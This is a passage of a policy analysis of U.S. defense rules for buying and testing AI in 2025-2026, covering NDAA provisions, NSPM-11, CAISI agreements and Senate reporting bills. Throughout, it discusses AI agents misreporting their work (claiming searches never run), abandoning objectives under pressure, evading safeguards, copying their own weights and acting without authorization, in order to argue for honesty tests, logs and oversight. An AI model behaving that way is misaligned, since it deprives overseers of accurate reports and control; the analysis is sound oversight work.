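In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO, which has to lead the work, from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. To test model behavior, the team would most need the expertise of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's Responsible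 AI plan were incomplete. A council that brings the department's components together on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the mission stays the same and that existing programs continue. The new name does not change the statutory deadlines.

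### The steering committee on advanced AI

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) creates a committee of senior officials to write policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system. This includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities at any task. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar committee with the same April 2026 deadline in U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, so its members outrank those of the assessment team.

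Part of the committee's task applies to current models, because it must develop a strategy for "advanced or general purpose" AI, which describes today's frontier models well. The strategy must include guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and an assessment of commanders' ability to override AI through technical or other controls. The override assessment is closer to goal stability than anything in section 1533, because an override matters most when a system has stopped doing what its commander wants. But an override only limits the damage after a failure, and only if someone notices the failure, so an officer who reads a false report that the agent restored every account has no reason to use it.

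The committee has to meet at least once every three months, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They add that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that its senior members may delegate the work. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public evidence that it existed. In March, Senator Jim Banks's office published a letter in which he stressed the committee's importance to competition with China (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). According to Basumallik and colleagues, he also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

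The report due by January 31, 2027 should be the first public document from these provisions. It will show whether the committee considered how models behave, but it does not have to set rules for buying them. The committee ends on December 31, 2027, a day before the deadline for assessing major systems.

### Why security reached contractors and behavior did not

One of the two sections on security, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), orders a department-wide policy on threats such as jailbreaks, tampering and model theft, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Following those standards could produce the logs that an honesty test needs, but their stated purpose is to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

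U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary to write a security framework for AI and then amend the defense supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow it. The requirement covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under "a contract or other agreement". That wording seems broad enough to include other transaction agreements like OpenAI's, which the truth-seeking mandate does not cover.

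Whether a fault is a matter of security or behavior can depend on its cause. Suppose an agent claims searches it never ran because an enemy poisoned its training data. Section 1513 requires the department to make contractors guard against that. The section does not apply if the agent does the same thing because ordinary training rewarded reports that sounded complete, although the analyst reads the same false report. Apollo Research argues that the security sections could help against misalignment that an attacker induces, which is true but leaves out misalignment that developers cause by accident. Section 1513 does mention software for evaluating a model's trustworthiness, but as one of the assets that contractors must protect.

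Contractors do not have to comply yet. Ferraro (2026) notes in *CMMC For AI?* that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, which the new framework must extend, began with a defense act for fiscal 2020 but took effect only recently. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, given the January 2026 memorandum.

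Still, security requirements have a route into contracts, and the simplest explanation is that the route already existed. Congress could tell the department to draw on published cybersecurity standards and an established certification scheme, and the department's own offices know how to enforce such rules. Under an instruction that took effect in September 2026, components developing proprietary software may use only AI tools that meet the department's AI cybersecurity guide and have formal approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. No comparable standard for honesty was available to cite. Security duties are also easier to write into a contract, because a company can promise to encrypt a file but can promise only a low rate of false reports.

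This explains why Congress set no honesty threshold, but not why it provided no way to put the assessment framework into contracts. In section 1513, Congress told the department to develop security standards and then put them into contracts. It could have done the same for the framework by adding one sentence to section 1533, whatever the team decided to include. The October 2026 truth-seeking clauses also show that if the White House wants a rule about a model's output, officials can put it into contracts without an agreed way to measure compliance.

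Lobbying may partly explain the security procurement provision. ARI says it directly advocated for the provision, and it argued that the purchasing requirements would give vendors a market incentive to build in protection. The department's vendors were also used to security clauses. Apollo Research had published recommendations on testing for misaligned behavior earlier in 2025, but they concerned the department's own trials, which need no new clause in a vendor's contract. Bills for fiscal 2027 would go further and require contractors to report deceptive or unauthorized behavior.

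A rule in the September software instruction could help with behavior in the meantime. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and review it as rigorously as code a person wrote, and a person must approve AI changes to functions critical to safety or security. The rule does not depend on whether the model is honest. An intelligence office could similarly check its agent's list of searches against the database logs before an analyst relies on it.

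## The June 2026 presidential memorandum and testing by other agencies

On June 5, 2026, less than six months after Congress ordered the assessment framework, President Trump signed a new AI policy for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It replaced NSM-25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. The White House's unclassified text, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs the agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Steerable" and "controllable" come closer to alignment than anything in the Pentagon's own purchasing rules, but neither is on the memorandum's list of what the agencies must test.

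### What the 2024 memorandum required

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) separated testing whether a model could be dangerous in anyone's hands from testing whether it was fit for a particular government job. It assigned the first kind of testing to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI. AISI was to arrange voluntary tests with developers, before and after a model's release, for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". Its first tests had to measure, among other things, whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", which tests ability rather than alignment.

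Biden specified that AISI was not responsible for evaluating systems for the government's own national security use. The agency that wanted a system still judged whether it was fit for the job, so the Pentagon never needed AISI's approval to buy a model, even under the older policy.

A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024), set the detailed rules for agencies. Its strictest requirements applied to "high-impact" uses, where a model's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, for example to national security or civil liberties. An agency had to document the expected benefits, the risks and the ways the system might fail, and test the system in a realistic context to confirm that it would perform as intended. Where practicable, it also needed an evaluation from an authority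 that had not helped develop the system. If the tests did not confirm the expected performance, the agency "should not use the AI system", a stricter rule than any in the department's own test instruments.

Using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence counted as high-impact, so an office that let its agent publish summaries without an analyst would have had to test the agent first. A careful tester might have listed searches that never ran among the possible failures. But the framework did not mention honesty, and a tester could have read "perform as intended" to mean that the summaries were accurate. Agencies also had to warn readers when a report came from AI alone, but that warning would not have identified which searches to doubt.

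In NSM-25, Biden also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to recommend changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, including "objective metrics" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems. An honesty metric in the regulation could have reached many vendors' contracts. The recommendations were due in May 2025, four months after Trump took office. Trump included no similar order in the 2026 memorandum.

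| Practice | 2024 memorandum and framework | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | In a realistic context before any high-impact use | For security and functionality, with no stated timing or conditions |
| Independent review | Where practicable, for high-impact uses | None stated |
| Banned uses | A list that included removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
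| Waivers | From a risk practice, for up to a year and renewable, with public yearly totals | From the order to drop a vendor, for up to a year, reported to the White House |
| Purchasing | Metrics for safety, security and trustworthiness | A review to bring in new models faster |

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. He ordered a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and asked that it stay close to the rules for ordinary federal AI where appropriate. Some of the old practices could return through that policy or a classified annex.

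### Whether "steerable" and "controllable" call for an alignment test

The memorandum defines all four terms. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. An accuracy score measured under enough different conditions could satisfy both definitions.

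Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is close to alignment, but it describes people's control over the system rather than how the system later behaves. A developer might easily steer an agent toward an objective that the agent later abandons under pressure, as happened in the playlist case. A test of steerability would detect this only if the tester applied pressure and kept measuring.

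The definition also leaves open whose objectives count. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent. He is probably right, given how firmly Trump rejects control by vendors. On that reading, a tester would know how to score a refusal of a lawful order, something that was unclear in the dispute with Anthropic.

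Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. This definition provides the best argument for an honesty test. If a command's network defenders learn what their agent did only from the agent's own report, they are no longer monitoring it when that report is false. A tester checking controllability would then have to compare reports with logs, or confirm that the defenders don't depend on the reports. But an official could also claim that a status screen and an off switch meet the definition.

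Trump's order on testing does not mention steerability or controllability. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. Most of these are standard goals of computer security, and only reliability is also among the four design words. Trump ordered research on steerability and controllability instead. That may be sensible, since the methods are immature, but some usable tests already exist, such as *AgentDecept*'s comparison of reports with logs.

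The NSA is the agency most likely to write any alignment test under the memorandum. Trump gave the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but he set no pass mark. The memorandum mentions "conformity verification", which means checking a system against a specification, so the methods would cover honesty if the specification included it. Trump's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before publication, which is required only "where appropriate". Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

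Nguyen calls the resulting standard "precise" and says that in practice it requires testing before deployment, monitoring during use and the ability to cut off a system that goes wrong. The definitions are clear, but a precise standard would also need numerical limits, such as the share of false reports an agency will accept. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it.

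The assurance policy also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make testing easier, because vendors would have to declare each material change and the department would know when to repeat its tests. That would have helped with a case like Grok's.

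The same clause could delay a repair. If a developer discovered that its model sometimes reports searches it never ran, and had a corrected version ready, it would need approval to install that version and could not switch off the faulty one. The department has good reasons to want this, since a commander can't lose a system in the middle of an operation. But the memorandum does not require the developer to report the defect or the department to decide quickly. The clause may also conflict with OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company runs classifiers in its own cloud, if officials decide that blocking a request counts as preventing use.

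### Several vendors and a "pattern of conduct"

Trump gave the Secretary of War and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update their procurement processes so that they could rapidly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. He wanted to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff. Hegseth's 30-day rule has the same aim. Trump did not ask the agencies to add a test to the procurement process.

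In its *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, the White House blames NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. The second charge doesn't match the text of NSM-25, in which Biden asked for a competitive market and simpler processes for companies without experienced contracting teams, though it may better describe what happened in practice. The department already had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks a month before Trump signed the new memorandum, so on this point he was mostly endorsing what it was already doing.

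Having several vendors makes it easier to act on a bad test result, because an office with three approved models can stop using one that reports searches it never ran and keep using the other two. It also makes more work for testers, who would have to examine each vendor's new releases.

In the memorandum, Trump told the Secretary of War and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policies. They may terminate for default, which requires a breach by the company, or for convenience, which does not. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency may grant a waiver if it needs the relationship, including for testing arrangements, so the department could keep evaluating a model from a vendor it had dropped.

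The policies that vendors must respect include the one on steerable and controllable systems, so an official could argue that a company shows such a pattern, and falls under this order, if it repeatedly delivers models that mislead users with false reports. But the order refers to the conduct of companies. The Council on Foreign Relations editors who introduce the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz read it as covering companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes the pattern more broadly as conduct inconsistent with administration policy.

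In practice, the order is more likely to catch refusals than false reports. A user knows immediately when a model refuses a request, but not when it gives a false report. To show a pattern of false reports, officials would need test results or logs, and the memorandum does not direct anyone to collect them for this purpose.

### What the department has issued since June

The 90-day orders came due on September 3 and the 120-day orders on October 3. No published results were found from either set of orders, which called for a revised directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy, a procurement review and a set of test methods. This is weak evidence that the agencies are late, because some of these documents may be classified or internal.

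The department issued two documents that affect AI purchases, but public accounts do not connect either to the memorandum. One is the software instruction that took effect on September 8. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, it makes other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings the default ways to buy software, and it connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and release new versions. A program could use that connection to run an honesty benchmark on every new version of an agent, but the accounts of the instruction mention no such test.

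MeriTalk reports that the instruction also requires vendors of approved AI coding tools to let designated authorities audit and monitor how people use them. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software. An auditor could use this access and these records to check whether a coding agent ran the tests it claimed to have run. A similar clause for agents that search intelligence databases would provide logs, which most of the department's other public requirements don't require.

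The other document is the October guidance on "truth-seeking" models, which carries out older White House orders. Crowell & Moring expected the four policies in NSPM-11 (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) to become contract requirements as well. If they do, the wording of the assurance clause will determine whether a vendor has to show anything about how its model behaves or only promise not to disable the model.

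### Whether the change removed safeguards

Reactions to the memorandum differed partly because commentators focused on different parts of it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that Trump pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. But Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group ARI, argues that updating military AI policies and hiring technical talent will help modernize defense institutions.

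Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change. He points out that both presidents made commanders and other humans accountable for how the military uses AI, which experts from both parties have long wanted. But he thinks accountability within the chain of command works only if the people enforcing it respect outside checks, and he questions whether this White House does. Nguyen is more confident and thinks the administration treats both speed and safeguards as requirements.

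Horowitz is persuasive on accountability but less so on testing. Biden's framework required agencies to take specific steps before a high-impact use and told them not to proceed if the tests went badly. Trump replaced these requirements with general aims and instructions to write new rules. EPIC's criticism is fair as a description of June 2026. Whether it remains fair depends on the governance policy that was due in September, which might restore most of the old practices. The loss for alignment evaluation is smaller than it looks, because the old framework did not require an honesty test either. It did impose a general duty to test, which officials could have used to justify one.

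Nguyen also says that the new approach brings testing in-house, whereas Biden relied on a civilian standards body. This is true of tests for dangerous capabilities but not of purchasing decisions, which Biden had also left to the Pentagon.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The civilian tests continued under CAISI, although Trump's memorandum does not mention it and is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, when it was still called AISI. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for evaluations before deployment and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI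 National Security Testing*. All four developers that received the Pentagon's 2025 awards now have agreements with CAISI.

The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes them as covering frontier capabilities and AI security, and notes that developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed. Testers want such versions because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of malware if it refuses every question on the subject. The government would also want to know what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals.

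Testing a model without its safeguards is of limited use to a purchasing officer, because the office receives the version with safeguards, which may behave differently as an agent. If CAISI finds that an unrestricted model can break into a test network, the Pentagon learns something important about what the model could do for an enemy, but very little about whether the released version will stay within its permissions when a logistics clerk asks it to reorder parts. To find that out, CAISI would have to test the released version on ordinary tasks and read the logs. It has the skill to do so, since it has already found cheating in the logs of its own agent evaluations.

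No public requirement was found that makes any defense purchase depend on a CAISI result. The agreements are between CAISI and the developers, and taking part is voluntary. The framework Congress ordered from the Pentagon in 2025 must include procedures for relying on other agencies' assessments, but it is not due until June 2027. The department could act sooner by making a CAISI evaluation one of the success metrics in a prototype agreement. It may also see CAISI's results informally and take them into account, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

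Relying on CAISI would also mean relying on its independence. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still has no commercial stake in the models it tests, which is an advantage over the developers' own evaluations. But the White House wants the military to have new models without delay, and testers who answer to it could feel pressure to finish early or soften bad results.

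There may be fewer foreign test results as well. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) described a report that the administration wanted to make sure U.S. systems were secure before developers shared models with partners. Delaying access might protect American networks, but it would also leave a Pentagon buyer with fewer outside evaluations to compare with the developer's.

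### Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 talks

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) describes the two as a dual strategy of rapid adoption and stronger cybersecurity without what the White House calls burdensome regulation. The order sets up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release those models to "trusted partners", who include operators of critical infrastructure.

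The order could solve part of the Pentagon's timing problem. Hegseth's 30-day deadline starts when a model becomes public. Since the NSA is part of the Defense Department, early access could give the department's own staff a covered model a month or more before then. But early access is for assessing cyber capabilities, and models are selected based on those capabilities too. A model with modest hacking skills would fall below the threshold even if it habitually fabricated searches.

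The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The paper, by Mingyan Liu, recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another step takes time but thinks the delay is manageable, since these centers already have cleared staff and secure facilities. Her criticism also applies to the test methods that the NSA has to write under NSPM-11, and the same centers could check those.

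The public cannot judge the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House produced under its new approach. The White House finalized it in August 2026 and had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *View*, an opinion column from early August, reported that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. Anthropic was therefore helping the White House decide how to test models while the Pentagon was excluding the company as a supply chain risk.

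The columnist accepts that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and notes that nobody would approve medicines or cars that way. But he thinks there is little to hide yet, because researchers don't understand language models well enough to certify one as safe. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would reasonably keep private. That is a good reason to keep the cyber benchmarks secret, but a weaker one for the whole framework, since an adversary would gain nothing from knowing, for example, that an agent must not claim work it hasn't done.

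The August talks may also have concerned purchasing. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported for Defense One that technology companies were proposing ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". This suggests that the companies connected safety measures with future sales. It does not show that the government made any contract depend on those measures, and Semafor's reporting on the framework concerned cybersecurity.

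## Bills that would make contractors report deceptive or unauthorized behavior

Two Senate bills would require developers to supply some evidence that their models mislead users, which the June 2026 memorandum does not direct anyone to gather. The earlier bill, S. 4656, lists "deceptive behavior" among the things a contractor would have to report, the plainest reference to deception found in any existing or proposed rule for defense purchases of AI. Developers would have to report only the behavior they had discovered. No record was found of either bill becoming law.

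### What S. 4656 would make developers report

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656 on June 2, 2026. Much of the bill would limit what the department may do with AI, and with some exceptions it would prohibit the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. Two other Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, also proposed limits on military AI that year, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. MeriTalk does not mention any duty on developers in its summary of their bills.

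Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require the Secretary of Defense to add a clause to AI contracts obliging companies that supply frontier models to report certain incidents. The deadline for the initial report would depend on the kind of incident.

| What the contractor discovers | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, including a model's own attempt to copy them out | 72 hours |
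| A foreign adversary's attempt to gain access or influence | 72 hours |
| A compromised supplier of software, hardware, cloud services or data | 72 hours |
| Tampering with training data, system prompts, safety filters or evaluations | 72 hours |
| A material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| "Materially concerning model behavior" | 7 days |
| Any other incident the Secretary specifies | None stated |

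The list of concerning behavior includes "deceptive behavior", "exploitation or evasion of safeguards" and "unauthorized autonomous action". It also includes abilities, such as much greater skill at cyberattacks and the capacity to automate research toward more powerful AI. The entry for unauthorized action would cover conduct that the truth-seeking clauses do not. For example, a developer might have to report an agent that ordered spare parts without permission, even if the agent was truthful about the order.

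The clause would apply to any "contract, task order, delivery order, or other agreement", which seems broad enough to include prototype agreements like OpenAI's. Agreements signed from 30 days after enactment would have to include it, and the department would have 90 days to add it to older ones. Vought's memorandum on unbiased AI was less strict, telling agencies to modify existing contracts only where practicable. S. 4656 covers only models that the Secretary designates as frontier models, so he would partly control which developers have to report.

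Gillibrand's bill does not define "deceptive". If the developer of the intelligence agent found in its own tests that the agent sometimes lists searches it never ran, its engineers might call this an error, since deception usually implies intent and a model's intent is hard to show. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing claims with logs. The bill gives the Secretary 90 days to issue guidance with examples of reportable incidents, and he could adopt the same method there. Until he issued it, contractors would have to report what "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material", and two companies could easily disagree about whether one false report in 200 is material.

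Contractors also don't have to report behavior they have already disclosed to the department. This keeps them from filing the same report every week, but it could hide worsening behavior. For example, a developer might state in a system card that its model occasionally overstates how much work it has finished. If a later version did so ten times as often, the developer could argue that the department already knew.

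The bill includes no penalty for failing to report. A contracting officer could treat a missing report as a breach of contract, but would first have to learn that the contractor had found something. The Secretary must pass any report to the contracting officer, the CDAO, the NSA's AI Security Center and several others, and notify the armed services committees within seven days. The bill does not require anyone to repair the model, test it again or stop using it.

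### An approval test without deception

Another part of S. 4656 would require testing before the department puts a "high-consequence" application into operation. These applications include AI that supports lethal targeting, cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems, autonomous weapons, and the analysis of individual Americans. A senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would first have to approve each application in writing and ensure that the department had completed realistic testing of "performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, suitability, and resilience", under adversarial conditions where feasible.

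Deception is not on that list, although the bill counts it among the incidents contractors must report. An agent that gives a targeting team accurate summaries but invents its search records could do well on all six properties if testers judged only the summaries. Gillibrand's bill would also require the department to complete the testing, but it sets no passing score. An official would be unlikely to sign after a disastrous trial, but the text leaves that decision to the official. Biden's framework had barred agencies from using a high-impact system if testing did not confirm its expected performance.

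Two of the other requirements would help a tester look for deception. The department must keep logs good enough to support an investigation, and it must document the application's known limitations and failure modes. If a developer had reported that its model fabricates searches, that would presumably count as a known failure mode, giving the approving official a reason to request a test for it. The bill doesn't require anyone to use such reports to decide what to test. Its sponsors could easily close this gap by adding honesty to the list of tested properties or by requiring that the official receive every report the contractor has filed on the model.

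The network defenders' agent, which changes firewall settings and disables accounts, might need no approval because it works on the department's own network, and the category for cyber operations covers effects outside that network. The Secretary could still designate it because it presents a risk of major mission failure.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

On September 29, 2026, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a narrower bill, S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It drew attention in October after Vincent (2026) reported on it in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Its notification system grew out of S. 4656, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

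The bill covers companies that have, or are seeking, defense contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The four developers that won awards in 2025 probably meet the research spending test. Each award has a $200 million ceiling, twice the contract threshold, but neither published account explains whether the ceiling or the amount actually spent would count. The second condition would also cover a large contractor that builds its product on another company's model, though it may know little about how the developer trained or tested that model.

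The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations on what these companies must disclose. Most of the disclosures concern security: how companies vet staff, who can access the model weights, how they guard against theft and tampering, and any suspected espionage or sabotage. Vincent reports that companies would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behavior. Neither account mentions deception by name, so an agent's false report would probably have to qualify as "concerning" to be covered.

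Companies would submit the information with any bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete. This is the bill's main improvement over S. 4656, under which a developer contacts the department only after an incident. Regular certification gives officials a document to ask questions about, and a company would have to sign a false statement to keep hiding a known problem.

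Contractors would have 72 hours to report a threat to national security, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model. Vincent describes the seven days as starting when the company discovers that the issue is material. Under S. 4656, they start when the company discovers behavior that a reasonable person would think likely to be material, which could be weeks earlier if the company investigates slowly.

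The bill would make only the reporting compulsory. It also calls for guidance on reducing insider threats, but companies would be free to ignore that guidance. They would have to tell the department how they control access to their models, but the bill would not require any particular controls. Similarly, a company that disclosed that its models often evaded safeguards would have met its duty under the bill.

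### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

Such provisions are most likely to become law through the annual defense policy act, because Congress reliably passes one. The House bill for fiscal 2027 initially had two relevant sections, which appeared in a May 2026 subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

One section would create a "rapid deployment framework" to get AI models onto the department's platforms within 30 days of public release. Hegseth's memorandum set the same target, which a later secretary could withdraw unless it were in statute. The framework would include adversarial testing, supply chain assessments, and a registry of each model's versions, performance, security status and compliance, but the section does not mention model behavior. It would require the department to integrate the framework with three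 earlier provisions, including the two on AI security from the fiscal 2026 act, but it does not name section 1533, which ordered the assessment framework. That list is not exhaustive, and the draft also requires compliance with all applicable rules on test and evaluation, so an honesty test adopted under section 1533 could still apply, though it would have to fit within the 30 days.

The other section would set up a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents. In some ways it covers false reports by AI systems better than either Senate bill does. Incidents include a system operating "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails" and near misses, in which a system behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. An analyst who discovered that the search of shipping records never ran could report it as a near miss even if no ship had been missed.

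The program would also need a way to obtain relevant logs and model information promptly. For the most serious incidents, officials would have to write a corrective action plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before the system could remain in use. No other reporting provision in these bills specifies what must happen to the model. The department could not punish staff or contractors solely for reporting in good faith. The draft's weakness is that it orders "prompt reporting" without specifying who must report, and it does not direct the department to put a reporting clause in contracts.

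Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a voluntary approach. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Secretary publish guidance on insider threats for AI contractors, and it states that no contractor has to adopt any of the measures. No record was found of whether the House accepted the amendment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own version on June 15, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). One of its acquisition provisions covers reporting on other transaction agreements, which might make prototype deals with developers easier to follow. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a provision Banks worked on in the defense act that would require contracted AI companies to report potential insider threats. That summary is about people working in the labs and does not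 mention how models behave.

In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found that the House bill is friendlier to industry and the Senate bill has more reporting requirements. Those reports would come mostly from the department itself. The Senate bill would also limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives, which is still a useful precedent because Congress attached no similar consequence to the deadlines in section 1533.

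The House passed its bill in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that on December 1 lawmakers were still negotiating the final act and arguing over whether to add limits on chip exports to China. No final text was found, and negotiators could change or drop any of these sections. S. 4656 and S. 5601 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless they pass before then, alone or inside the defense act. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and a large House majority, but Trump could still veto a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government.

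### Why a duty to report is not a duty to test

Unlike a duty to test, the reporting duty in both Senate bills applies only after someone has found deceptive or unauthorized behavior, and the bills let the developer decide how hard to look for it.

Suppose two developers sell the department agents that search databases. Developer A's agent falsely claims to have run a search in 0.5% of its reports, and Developer B's agent does so in 2%. Developer A runs 2,000 tasks before release and compares every report with the log, so it should find about ten false reports. Developer B checks only 20 tasks, so it has about a two-in-three chance of finding none.

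If both bills were law, Developer A would probably have to report its agent's behavior to the department within seven days. Developer B would probably have nothing to report, and every 90 days it could honestly certify that its disclosures were complete. An official comparing the two files would see a warning only about Developer A's agent, which misleads its users a quarter as often as Developer B's. Developer B would have broken no rule, because the "reasonable person" standard applies to behavior that a contractor has found. S. 4656 sets no minimum amount of testing, and the published accounts of S. 5601 mention none.

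The problem could grow over time. Under S. 4656, a report goes to the contracting officer, who decides whether to renew the contract, and the bill doesn't protect a company that reports candidly. Developer A might conclude that its 2,000 runs had brought it only trouble. It would still have strong reasons to keep testing, because an agent that fabricates searches will eventually annoy commercial customers too, but the bills would put developers that test at a slight disadvantage to those that don't.

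The regulations could correct much of this if they required each company to state how many runs it had checked, on what tasks, and whether it had compared the agent's reports with the logs. An official would then know that Developer B's clean record was based on 20 tasks. The certification in S. 5601 is a good place for this information because every covered company must file it. S. 4656 lets the Secretary add items to a report, but a developer with no incident files no report. A stronger rule would impose a duty to test by requiring both developers to run the same few hundred tasks.

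A reporting duty can still catch failures that no purchasing test would, because a behavior may first appear during training or after months of use on tasks that no tester thought of. The breaches involving AI agents in 2026 gave Congress a reason to want early warning. Reporting also doesn't delay delivery, so it is compatible with the 30-day rule. It would catch less on classified networks, where the developer may not see what its model does. Anthropic, for example, could not access Claude after the department deployed it. In that arrangement, the department's staff hold the logs and would have to notice the false reports themselves, so the House incident program is also needed.

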